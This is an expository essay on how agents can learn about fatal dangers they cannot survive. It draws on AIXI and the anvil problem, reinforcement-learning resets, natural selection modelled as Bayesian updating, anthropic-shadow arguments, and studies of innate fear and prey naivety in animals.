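# Learning about death across many lifetimes: natural selection, training episodes and populations of agents

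## The problem of a single life and the reply from many lives

The single-lifetime problem is that an agent with one life and no restarts cannot learn by experience which actions destroy it, because a fatal mistake leaves no learner to draw a lesson from it. The problem applies to anything that learns by trial and error, whether an animal, a robot or a program with access to a company's files. Yet nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

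A common reply is that few agents start from nothing. Animals descend from survivors, engineers put robots through thousands of simulated crashes before selling them, and agents in a group can learn from the loss of one member. On this view, the deaths an agent needs to learn from have already happened to others. How much of the problem this solves depends on what these processes preserve from each death and how widely it applies.

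### The anvil problem

A well-known illustration concerns AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and shifts weight towards those that have predicted correctly so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture. No computer could run AIXI, but it remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI", the theory that includes AIXI, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

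*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how AIXI and its environment exchange signals in a loop. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each signal depends on everything exchanged before it. AIXI's hypotheses cover only the environment's responses, not the computation that picks the actions, which happens outside the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

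Suppose such a learner controls a robot with an anvil within reach. Some of its hypotheses predict that the camera picture will go black after the anvil falls on the robot, and others predict a large reward. None of them includes the possibility that the thing choosing the actions will cease to exist. The robot has never dropped an anvil on itself, so it has no experience that counts against the hypotheses predicting a reward, and it may drop the anvil to find out. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), credits the point to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the stronger claim that AIXI will at some point do this "just to see what happens". The argument doesn't establish that it will, because a robot that has learned that damaged motors earn less reward might avoid anvils for that reason alone. The wiki entry also mentions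 a proposed change to how AIXI acts after actions it would not itself have chosen, which may remove the problem in practice.

The anvil story mixes two separate difficulties. An agent may be unable to represent its own death, or it may be able to represent it but have no way of finding out what would cause it.

Theorists have made progress on representation. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next inputs can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further input. If the probabilities after some action add up to 0.97, the chance of death is 0.03. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state of zero reward. Other repairs try to represent the agent's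 own computation. Wyeth and Hutter think well of a version that widens the set of hypotheses to include agents like AIXI, though it too needs unlimited computing power.

None of this supplies evidence, and that shortage of evidence is the single-lifetime problem. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses that differ only in that one gives every step a chance L of death. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 1 − L. If L is 1 per cent and the agent starts from even odds, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 27 per cent after 100 survived steps and below 1 per cent after 500. The agent then puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 in 15,000, but if the dangerous hypothesis is true, the chance is still 1 in 100.

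Martin and colleagues prove in general that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes, however risky the environment is. The agent updates correctly, but the only observation that could raise the odds of the hypothesis that the environment is dangerous is the agent's own death, after which it can no longer update.

Martin and colleagues describe an exception, in which an agent stands beside a cliff. If it starts out believing that a jump would be fatal, it never jumps, so it learns nothing about jumping from its survival and its belief doesn't change. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. A mistaken fear can therefore last as long as a correct one.

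The agent's initial beliefs therefore matter a great deal. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent whose interaction with the world formally never ends. Such an agent can learn about being switched off temporarily because it finds a gap in its record when it wakes, much as a patient does after a coma. To reason about a permanent end, it would need either sufficient prior belief in one or past visits to such situations. Because real death allows no past visits, the agent has to rely on prior belief, which must come from somewhere other than its present life.

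### Agents, episodes and resets

Much of the argument over how agents learn about death uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, count anything as an agent if it observes its environment, maps the observation to an action and takes that action. The mapping is the agent's policy. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

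Engineers usually divide training into episodes. Imagine a robot learning, in simulation, to cross a landing at the top of a staircase. Every episode begins with the robot at the same door. If it goes over the edge, it reaches a terminal state, which means the episode ends and no more reward follows. The simulator then performs a reset, which puts the robot back at the door undamaged and undoes everything it did. After thousands of falls, its policy keeps it away from the edge. In deployment, the robot works on real stairs, where no reset is available.

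Resets keep a small risk of irreversible failure from accumulating across episodes. Let ε be the chance, at each step, of entering a state from which there is no way back. The chance of avoiding such a state for t steps is (1 − ε)^t. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, uses this formula to compare agents with and without resets. If ε is 1 in 1,000, an episode of 100 steps reaches an irreversible state about 9.5 per cent of the time, and the next episode starts clean. Without resets, the same policy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 steps and roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

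*REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that an agent without resets will inevitably fail permanently wherever it cannot avoid irreversible hazards completely. This is slightly too strong. If ε falls quickly enough over time, the product levels off above zero, and the agent has a real chance of lasting indefinitely. But ε falls only if the agent gets better at avoiding the hazards, and it cannot learn about these hazards by running into them.

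A situation is irreversible if some available action leads to states from which the agent cannot recover its earlier options. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure irreversibility by the time and energy needed to undo a change, so smashing a glass jar is much less reversible than taking off its lid. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses examples from software agents, whose deleted records, sent messages and committed payments can have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next. An agent that deletes the wrong record can still be more careful with the next one. Death is the limiting case because the agent no longer exists to learn from the mistake.

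### Outer process and inner learner

In ordinary usage, the robot in the simulator learned from its own death, since "the agent" fell several thousand times and improved. This usage works because a simulated fall damages nothing that takes part in the learning. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that much of a simulated agent, including the algorithm that selects its policy, is insulated from the simulated world. They distinguish its terminal states from those of a mortal agent, which cannot recover through an outside reset.

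Counting each episode as one life is clearer. The individual that went over the edge in episode 212 learned nothing from the fall. The training algorithm, which ran across all the episodes, changed the policy that later episodes started with.

An outer process outlives individual agents and changes later ones in response to earlier deaths. Natural selection and the training algorithm are both examples. The inner learner is the individual agent, which learns within one life, starting from what the outer process gave it. Examples include an animal that learns where to find water in a dry season and a deployed robot that learns which of a building's floors are slippery. Some deployed systems hardly adapt at all and depend almost entirely on what they inherited.

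The outer process might give the inner learner a fixed habit, such as staying a metre away from any staircase. It might instead give it a belief about what falling does to robots, or a built-in source of negative reward, like pain. All three could produce the same behaviour at a staircase. They might produce different behaviour at an open lift shaft, because the habit applies only to stairs, while the belief covers anything a robot can fall down.

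### The reply as an argument

The reply from many lives relies on death data, which is information about what kills or permanently disables agents of some kind. This information comes from the ends of lives other than the learner's current one. The reply has three premises.

1. Deaths outside the current life carry information about what kills.
2. Some process that outlives the individual records this information and shapes later individuals with it.
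3. What the process records applies to the dangers that those individuals will meet.

Defenders of the reply conclude that the single-lifetime problem matters little in practice. They can accept that no individual ever learns from its own death, but they deny that this disadvantages individuals much.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but deaths can carry very little information. A death helps identify a cause only when compared with lives that went differently. Records of a hundred wrecked robots don't show which action was to blame without records of what the intact ones did. An action that kills once in ten thousand tries will not stand out after a handful of deaths, and a danger that has not yet killed anyone has produced no data. The dead also have to resemble the living in relevant ways, since a drop that ruins an eighty-kilogram robot may not harm a small drone.

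The clearest counterexample to the second premise is a danger that also destroys whatever would record the death. A catastrophe that wipes out a whole population, for example, leaves no descendants to inherit the lesson. The recorder may also survive but fail to detect the death. *REVERSAL-BENCH* gives a technical example in which a system at rest and a system trapped for good both produce an unchanging sequence of states, so software that classifies states by their order in time cannot distinguish them. A process can also register the death correctly but pass on too narrow a lesson, such as a policy that avoids only one particular staircase.

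The third premise is the most contested, partly because it is the hardest to check. An investigator can examine a training run or a lineage to see whether deaths changed what came afterwards. But whether those changes suit a new danger can't be tested directly until the danger arrives, and an agent without resets may not survive the test. The argument also depends most on this premise. Almost everybody agrees that past deaths help when a new danger closely resembles an old one. The disagreement is about dangers unlike anything in the record, for which an agent would most need to learn from its own experience.

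*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* provides a more exact way to state the disagreement. Its model defines a distance between situations and assumes that an agent can transfer knowledge between them, less reliably the further apart they are. The agent can also recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask a mentor for help. Without a mentor, whether transferred knowledge keeps the agent safe depends on how fast reliability falls with distance, and on whether the agent's measure of distance matches the one that matters for survival. For example, an agent that judges distance by appearance might fail to apply what it learned about staircases to an open lift shaft, which looks quite different but is dangerous for the same reason. It might also avoid a painted edge on a flat floor, which looks very like a staircase but is harmless.

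Opinions differ widely on how well a strong learner would cope with unfamiliar dangers. In Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, one speaker expects an agent trained on eight deadly things to predict the ninth, while the other expects it to learn only what its programmers consider deadly. Even if the premise held for ninety-nine dangers in a hundred, an agent with one life could still die of the remaining one. The strongest evidence against the premise would be a population of agents with a long record of deaths that reliably avoided familiar dangers but did no better than untrained agents against a new kind of danger. The reply would be much stronger if their advantage shrank only slowly as the dangers became less familiar.

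## How natural selection extracts information from deaths

Natural selection is the oldest outer process, and it changes a species' behaviour through deaths without any individual learning anything. Suppose that some animals of a species are cautious and others bold, and that offspring take after their parents. If a predator kills more of the bold animals, a larger share of the next generation will be born cautious. An inborn fear of hawks could arise this way.

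### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Biologists describe this process with the discrete replicator equation:

x_i′ = x_i f_i / f̄

Here x_i is type i's present share of the population, and x_i′ is its share one generation later. The type's fitness, f_i, is the average number of offspring its members leave. The average fitness of the whole population, f̄, is the sum of x_i f_i over all types. A type's share therefore grows when its fitness is above f̄ and shrinks when its fitness is below f̄.

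Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, sets this equation beside Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H_i in the light of evidence E:

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) P(E | H_i) / P(E)

The two formulas match term by term. In an example population, half the animals are cautious and half are bold. In each generation a predator kills 5 per cent of the cautious animals and 10 per cent of the bold ones before they breed. The survivors all have the same number of offspring, so that number cancels out and survival rates can stand in for fitness.

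| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation | Value for the cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis before the evidence | Present share, x_i | 0.50 |
| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Fitness, f_i | 0.95 |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Average fitness, f̄ | 0.925 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence | Next share, x_i′ | about 0.514 |

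In this example, an animal picked at random before the attacks has a 50 per cent chance of being cautious. Someone who then learns that it survived should raise that probability to about 51.4 per cent, which is also the share of cautious animals among the survivors.

The usual measure of the information in such an update is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of x_i′ log₂(x_i′ / x_i) over the types. Here it is about 0.0005 bits. A change from an even split to an entirely cautious population would be one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Each generation multiplies the odds that an animal is cautious by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, so cautious animals take about 170 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent.

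Natural selection uses little of the information available in deaths. In a population of 10,000, the predator kills 250 cautious animals and 500 bold ones in the first generation. That difference is more than nine times what chance would typically produce, so a biologist who counted the bodies would be almost certain that bold animals die more often. Yet the share of cautious animals in the population rises by only 1.4 percentage points.

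Even so, selection moves in the right direction, because it acts on ways of behaving that are all tried in the same world, and it favours those that work best there. A lone learner that updates on its own survival goes wrong because it is choosing between hypotheses about the world, and survival favours the hypothesis that the world is safe, even when it isn't.

### What the equation leaves out

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, accepted that natural selection corresponds to Bayes' rule but thought the correspondence did little more than match labels. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) gives the correspondence more weight, treating Bayesian updating and natural selection as cases of one general law. But a shared form doesn't make the two processes equally capable.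 According to *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025), the match is exact for organisms that reproduce asexually, carry one copy of each gene and change by selection alone. Real populations also undergo mutation, drift and, in sexual species, the reshuffling of genes.

Mutation can introduce new types, which selection alone cannot do. If a type's share is zero, the replicator equation keeps it at zero, just as Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. A population of uniformly bold animals can lose any number of members to a predator without becoming more cautious, until a mutation produces a cautious one. But mutations also damage existing adaptations. Frank points out that at equilibrium, selection gathers information exactly as fast as other evolutionary forces destroy it.

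Drift is the random change in a population's make-up that occurs when some animals leave more offspring than others by luck. In an evenly split population of 10,000, drift typically changes the number of cautious animals by about 50 in a generation. The predator in the example changes it by about 135, so its effect is soon clear, but drift would hide the effect of a much weaker danger.

The equation also doesn't record why anything died, because it combines all the causes of death that affect a type into one number, the type's fitness. By Frank's formula, selection changes the average value of any trait by the covariance between that trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Suppose that the cautious animals happen to weigh 1 kilogram and the bold ones 1.2 kilograms. One generation of attacks then lowers the average weight by nearly 3 grams, even if weight has no effect on which animals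 the predator catches. Later generations inherit both lightness and a habit of staying near cover, but no information about which of the two kept their ancestors alive. If a predator that hunts in the undergrowth later replaces the first one, the inherited habit becomes dangerous.

Bettencourt and colleagues treat each type as an implicit prediction of its environment and set its fitness in proportion to the probability it assigns to the conditions that actually occur. Over a long history, the types whose predictions best match the frequencies of those conditions grow fastest. This limits what selection can learn from deaths, because a condition that has never occurred doesn't affect a type's growth, however badly the type would fare in it. Two types that differ only in how they would respond to a new kind of predator therefore have the same fitness until it arrives.

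### How much information a generation can gather

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit on how much information selection can accumulate in one generation. They start from the probabilities of the states a population might reach under selection, and measure how far these differ from the probabilities without selection. If selection has completely settled n positions in a DNA sequence, each of which could hold any of four chemical letters, it has stored 2n bits. The limit is:

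information gained per generation ≤ k N C

N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies among members of the population, averaged over the states the population might be in. If every type has the same fitness, C is zero, and selection gathers no information however many animals die.

C has the same formula as the divergence in the predator example, which was about 0.0005 bits, so the limit for 10,000 asexual animals is about 5 bits per generation. The 0.0005 bits measure how far the shares moved, while the 5 bits measure how improbable that move would have been under drift alone. Even a small move is improbable in a large population. The population cannot keep gaining 5 bits a generation from one gene, because a gene with two variants can determine at most one bit of an animal's genetic make-up.

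The proof treats selection as control over a random process. It adds up how much selection changes the probabilities in each generation, and shows that the information in the final population cannot exceed the total. The result holds in the standard models of populations of constant size, including those with sexual reproduction or selection that changes over time. Constant size matters because it ties fitness to the expected number of offspring. That number lies between zero and the most the organism can produce, which limits how much fitness can vary.

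Selection gets the most information out of a given amount of fitness variation when it acts weakly on each gene. Weak selection can yield up to N bits per unit of C, because drift causes most of the change in a variant's frequency and selection only shifts the probabilities of where the population ends up. At the opposite extreme, only the carriers of one variant reproduce, and the variant takes over in a single generation. This yields one bit per unit of C, because strong selection uses most of the fitness variation to make the change happen quickly.

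Small effects can add up across many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a variant that raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection maintained about 0.09 bits of information at each gene, but 88 bits in the trait that the genes jointly controlled. The genes reshuffled freely between generations. Without reshuffling, a population maintains less information for the same variation in fitness, because good variants are inherited together with bad ones.

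Earlier theorists put the limit lower by a factor of N, the population size. Using the new limit, Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in principle have specified a tenth of the human genome, or 600 million bits, in about a million generations. They doubt that it did, since some of the selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains. Still, limited storage is probably not the main weakness of the reply from many lives. The tighter constraint is that selection for avoiding any one danger draws on the same limited variation in fitness as selection for digestion, disease resistance and everything else that affects the number of offspring.

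### Evolution against a faster learner

Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, compared how fast evolution and a Bayesian learner find out which of two types is fitter. They modelled evolution as a Moran process, which keeps a population at a fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, with the odds favouring the fitter type, and its offspring replaces another individual at random. In the main comparison the population had 1,000 members, half of each type, and one type was twice as fit as the other. The researchers took the majority type as evolution's current answer and that type's share of the population as a measure of confidence.

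The Bayesian learner was given the information that one type was twice as fit as the other, but not which. At each step it set the population to the mixture that would make the next change most informative, observed the change and applied Bayes' rule. Averaged over 12,000 runs, its confidence levelled off after roughly 100 steps. Evolution took roughly 10,000 steps, or about ten generations in a population of 1,000, though its confidence fluctuated much less.

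Much of the learner's advantage in accuracy seems to come from its choice of experiments. When Miller-Dickson and colleagues had a Bayesian learner only follow the population as it evolved, its error rate was close to that of the majority type. Evolution cannot choose its experiments, and as the fitter type spreads, the population moves away from the most informative mixtures.

The comparison favors the Bayesian learner, which had to choose between only two possible answers and could rearrange the population at will. Deaths in the model are also random, and fitness affects only births, so the result is more about the speed of selection in general than about its use of information from deaths. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slowness may even help a population by keeping it from committing too early to a wrong answer. But slowness is a disadvantage when the danger changes, because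 a lesson that takes many generations to spread may be out of date by the time most animals have it.

### Rare dangers

A danger can be deadly to every animal that meets it and still be too rare for selection to act on. In organisms with a single copy of each gene, selection starts to outweigh drift when the product Ns is around 1. Here s is the difference in fitness per generation, and N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Formulas for organisms with two copies of each gene differ by a small factor.

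Suppose a hazard kills one careless animal in a million per generation and never kills a cautious one, and that caution has no disadvantages. The selective advantage of caution, s, is then 0.000001. With an effective population of 10,000, which Hledík and colleagues use in their calculation for humans, Ns is only 0.01. If half the animals are careless, the hazard kills one of them every 200 generations on average, while drift changes the number of cautious animals by about 50 every generation. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the formulas of Hledík and colleagues give a long-run average of about 50.5 per cent cautious animals, compared with 50 per cent without the hazard.

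Selection would begin to outweigh drift only once the effective population reached about a million. Even in a far larger population, caution would take about nine million generations to rise from 1 to 99 per cent. If caution lowered fitness in other ways by more than one in a million, for example by slightly reducing the chance of finding food, selection would favour carelessness instead.

These figures apply to single hazards. A disposition that protects against a thousand separate one-in-a-million hazards has an s of about 0.001, which gives an Ns of 10 in the same population of 10,000. Selection can therefore favour general wariness even where it cannot favour a response to any single hazard. This strengthens the reply from many lives, because general wariness might also protect against hazards that no ancestor met. But selection favours such a disposition only if it protects against all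 thousand hazards and its drawbacks reduce fitness by less than its protection raises it.

Some rare hazards kill many animals at once. For example, a flood might come once in a million generations and kill every careless animal. If any cautious animals were present, only they would be left after one generation. But drift may have eliminated them long before, in which case the flood would kill the whole population. In a population of 10,000, drift typically eliminates one of two equally fit variants within a few tens of thousands of generations, unless mutation keeps resupplying it.

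### Dangers that strike after reproduction

Frank's version of the equation defines fitness as a type's number of offspring, so a death counts only as far as it changes that number. If the predator attacked only animals that had finished breeding, it could kill every bold one without changing the share of bold animals in the next generation, as long as the parents' deaths did not harm their young. In species whose young depend on parents or grandparents, a death after breeding can still reduce the number of surviving descendants.

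Between these extremes, selection weakens as the danger comes later in life. Suppose the predator strikes after animals have had 90 per cent of their offspring. With the same death rates as before, the cautious type loses 0.5 per cent of its offspring and the bold type 1 per cent. Caution then takes about 1,800 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent, compared with 170 before.

Selection can favour a trait that makes death more likely. Suppose 90 per cent of bold animals escape a predator, compared with 95 per cent of cautious ones, but bold survivors have 10 per cent more offspring than cautious survivors. The relative fitness of bold animals is then 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.99, against 0.95 for cautious ones, so boldness spreads although it doubles the risk of being eaten. An inner learner that wants to stay alive thus inherits dispositions from a process that favoured survival only where it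 led to more descendants.

### Dangers that leave no survivors

If a danger kills every member of every type, average fitness is zero and the replicator equation requires division by zero. Harper's treatment excludes this case by assuming that average fitness is above zero. A population that dies out leaves no descendants to inherit the lesson. Other populations of the same species may live on elsewhere, but usually because the danger never reached them, in which case they carry no lesson from it. If a danger spares even a few animals, and they share a heritable trait that protected them, their descendants may all have it.

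Human beings can also look for past catastrophes in the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this record is misleading for the same reason, since nobody can find evidence of a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

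PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the result is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the true probability of the catastrophe is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly have ended humanity. They recommend using evidence independent of Earth's own history, such as surveys of near-Earth asteroids and observations of stellar explosions in other galaxies.

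Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this argument neglects the evidence from survival itself. Long survival would be very unlikely if deadly catastrophes were common, so it is evidence that they are rare. Suppose a species has lived through 22 periods and finds traces of two eruptions, each of which it had a 10 per cent chance of surviving. One hypothesis puts the chance of an eruption at 1 in 2 per period, and another at 1 in 11. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Once survival is known, the count of two eruptions favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1, because a species that survived at the higher rate would probably have had few eruptions. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, exactly the odds that two heads in 22 coin tosses would give for a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance.

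Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whom eruptions on Earth cannot harm. Unlike anyone on Earth, the Martian could have found Earth lifeless. But Thomas sees no reason for the two to estimate the eruption rate differently if they know the same facts about Earth's eruptions. This conclusion depends partly on how to treat one's own existence as evidence, which is disputed. On some views, the number of observers in a possible world affects how probable one should consider that world. Thomas defends the ordinary practice of matching beliefs to known chances. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting risk estimates for the effect, though its author describes the position as extremely uncertain.

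Thomas's calculation appears sound for someone who starts with an open mind about the eruption rate, but it can still mislead some survivors. If eruptions were frequent, the few species that lasted 22 periods with only two eruptions would reach the same reassuring conclusion and be wrong.

The argument also does not solve the problem for natural selection. A geologist can treat the absence of an extinction as evidence, but selection requires some animals to leave more offspring than others, and a catastrophe that has not happened does not cause that difference. Even for the geologist, four billion years of life on Earth provide evidence about the frequency of asteroid impacts and eruptions, which were possible throughout that time, but almost none about a danger that first appeared last year. Thomas accepts that there is little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

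## Innate fear and how it fares against new dangers

An animal inherits a nervous system but no account of how its ancestors died. The nervous system reacts to certain signs with alarm, learns some fears faster than others, hesitates before unfamiliar things and produces pain when the body is damaged. These traits help the inner learner in different ways, and some apply to a much wider range of dangers that no ancestor met.

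### What a living animal inherits

The most direct form of inherited fear is a fixed reaction to a particular sign of danger. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) gives the example of young rats, which fear the smell of fox urine. Heights and looming shadows also frighten animals that have had no chance to learn about them. In mammals, such signals often pass from the brain's sensory areas directly to the amygdala, a structure central to fear, and then to the areas that control movement, without involving the frontal cortex.

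Innate fear reactions are fast but imprecise. An inexperienced animal is safer if it fears everything long and slithering than if it fears only one venomous species. As it grows up, it learns which of the things that alarm it are harmless. The old fear stays in the brain alongside what the animal has learned, and can return. Innate fear is a form of cue-based avoidance, since a young rat can avoid fox urine without knowing what foxes do.

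An animal can also inherit a readiness to learn a fear, rather than the fear itself. Psychologists call this preparedness. Martin Seligman proposed that primates quickly learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors, and are slow to lose such fears. In experiments that pair pictures with mild electric shocks, human adults learn to fear snakes and spiders more readily than flowers, and these fears tend to last longer. A prepared animal still needs an experience to learn from, such as a painful bite or the sight of a frightened parent, so preparedness helps most with dangers that leave survivors or witnesses.

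Neophobia, a general wariness of the unfamiliar, seems better suited to new dangers because it doesn't require the danger to resemble anything in particular. Biologists have observed it in insects, reptiles, fish and humans, and usually measure it by how long an animal takes to approach food beside a strange object. But Dorfman and colleagues argue that nothing an animal consciously perceives is entirely new to it. In their model, the brain compares each new thing with past experiences, and the resulting caution combines inherited fears, fears learned from similar things and lessons about what is safe. Someone who met a three-headed dragon would hesitate partly because it was large and moving. If the model is right, even neophobia depends on similarity to something older.

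Wariness also costs an animal feeding time, so the amount of it that selection favours changes when predators arrive or disappear.

### Pain as an inherited warning

Pain responds to damage, whatever causes it. An animal that burns a paw on an ember learns to avoid fire, including fires large enough to kill it. Pain lets animals learn about many lethal dangers from injuries they survive, even dangers that didn't exist when pain evolved. For example, a child who touches a hot electric stove learns within a second that it is dangerous.

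A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their injuries show how much the rest of us rely on it. Some have blinded themselves by poking their eyes to see how others would react. Others have died after jumping off roofs to impress their friends. Even walking is risky. Most people shift their weight or sit down when a foot begins to hurt, but someone without pain may keep walking until the foot develops sores, which can become infected and lead to amputation.

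These people can be as intelligent as anyone else, and others can give them a great deal of death data by telling them which activities are dangerous. But they lack a signal that alerts them to damage as it happens and makes them want to stop. Their injuries are good evidence that natural selection passes on something that advice doesn't fully replace.

Pain helps an animal only if it survives the first encounter with a danger and feels the damage in time to respond. Carbon monoxide can kill a sleeping person who feels nothing. A predator's bite hurts, but the animal may not live to use the lesson. An animal has to fear dangers like these before they harm it.

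### Infants, spiders and scorpions

It is hard to tell which human fears are inherited, because adults have heard so much about snakes and spiders. So Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, tested six-month-old infants in Uppsala, Sweden. They measured the infants' pupils, which widen with arousal. In the first study, 16 infants saw eight pictures each of spiders, flowers, snakes and fish, with each picture shown for five seconds. The researchers matched spiders with flowers and snakes with fish for colour, size and brightness. The infants sat on their parents' laps, and the parents wore opaque glasses so that they couldn't react to the pictures.

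The infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 millimetres for flowers. The average was 0.16 millimetres for both snakes and fish. Hoehl and colleagues thought that infants might respond to all animals, or that seeing the snakes might have made them react to the similar-looking fish. They therefore showed only snakes to 16 new infants and only fish to another 16. The averages were 0.29 millimetres for snakes and 0.17 for fish, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

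In a commentary on the study, Denzer (2018) pointed out that spiders, unlike flowers, are animals, that they have more complex shapes than flowers, and that complexity alone can widen pupils. Denzer also rejected the idea that arousal had carried over from snakes to fish. If it had, infants who saw both should have had pupils as wide as those of infants who saw only snakes, but theirs were narrower. Finally, Denzer questioned whether spiders ever threatened primates much, and cited experiments in which nine-month-olds tried to grab moving snakes on a screen and toddlers took a keen interest in live, caged spiders and snakes.

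Denzer's first objection seems decisive against the comparison of spiders with flowers, which cannot separate a response to spiders from a response to animals in general. The second snake study largely avoids this problem, but its evidence is one borderline result from 32 infants. The toddlers' curiosity is weaker evidence against preparedness, which predicts that children will learn to fear snakes easily, not that they will fear them from the start. At most, the infant study suggests that snakes arouse infants in a way that could later help them learn to fear snakes.

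Since most spiders are harmless to people, some researchers have proposed that the fear of spiders is a fear of scorpions that has spread to their relatives. Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*, tested this with roughly a hundred participants. Each had to find a target on a screen and press a button, while a picture of a spider, scorpion, crab or snake in the centre distracted them. The more a participant feared spiders, the longer a picture of a spider delayed their response. The same was true of crabs, though the effect was somewhat weaker. Fear of spiders made no clear difference to the delay caused by scorpions or snakes.

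Landová and colleagues suggest that people who feared spiders mistook the crabs for spiders. If so, their fear depended on appearance, since it extended to harmless crabs but not to scorpions, which are venomous and related to spiders. The evidence for this is mixed. Fear of spiders slowed responses significantly more for spiders than for scorpions, but the difference between crabs and scorpions could easily have arisen by chance. The study also doesn't show how much of anyone's fear was inherited, because its participants had had their whole lives to learn about spiders.

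### Why prey miss a new predator

Animals that meet a new predator provide a more direct test of transfer. Prey naivety is the failure of prey to recognise, or respond effectively to, a predator with which their ancestors had no history. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016), in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, describe three levels of it. The most naive prey show no sign of recognising the predator. Others recognise it but defend themselves in a way that doesn't suit how it hunts. Prey at the third level choose a suitable defence, but the predator hunts too well for the defence to work.

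Australia has provided many examples. For most of their history, its native mammals had no mammalian predators except marsupials, such as quolls and Tasmanian devils. Marsupials diverged from placental mammals, the group that includes dogs and cats, about 160 million years ago. The dingo reached mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago, and Europeans brought domestic dogs, cats and foxes within roughly the last two centuries.

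If all meat-eaters smelled alike, fear of the old predators might have protected prey from the new ones. This idea has some support, because rats and mice instinctively avoid 2-phenylethylamine, a compound found at high concentrations in the urine of several placental carnivores. Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, compared the chemicals from the urine, droppings and bedding of four placental and three marsupial predators. They used a score that is 0 when samples differ no more between groups than within them, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. The score for marsupials versus placentals was 0.54 for urine, 0.37 for droppings and 0.24 for bedding.

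The groups differed in mixtures of dozens of compounds. No single compound accounted for more than 2.6 per cent of the difference between any two groups, so an inherited aversion to one chemical would not reliably identify meat-eaters. The researchers found no difference between dingoes and domestic dogs in any kind of sample. Cats differed from dingoes in urine and droppings but not detectably in bedding, which carries the smell of skin and fur. However, the study had only three to nine samples of each kind from each species, so it could have missed small differences.

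### The northern quoll

The northern quoll is a spotted marsupial predator that weighs between 240 grams and 1.1 kilograms, according to *A brief history of the northern quoll (Dasyurus hallucatus)* by Moore, Dunlop and colleagues (2021). In recent decades it has faced a danger unlike any its ancestors knew and an old danger that it had stopped fearing.

The new danger was the cane toad, a poisonous species that people introduced to Australia. Quolls treat toads as food, have no resistance to their poison and die after attacking a large one. Inherited fear does not protect quolls because the toad looks edible, and they cannot learn from the pain of an attack that kills them. Soon after the toads reached Kakadu National Park in northern Australia, quoll numbers crashed and several populations disappeared.

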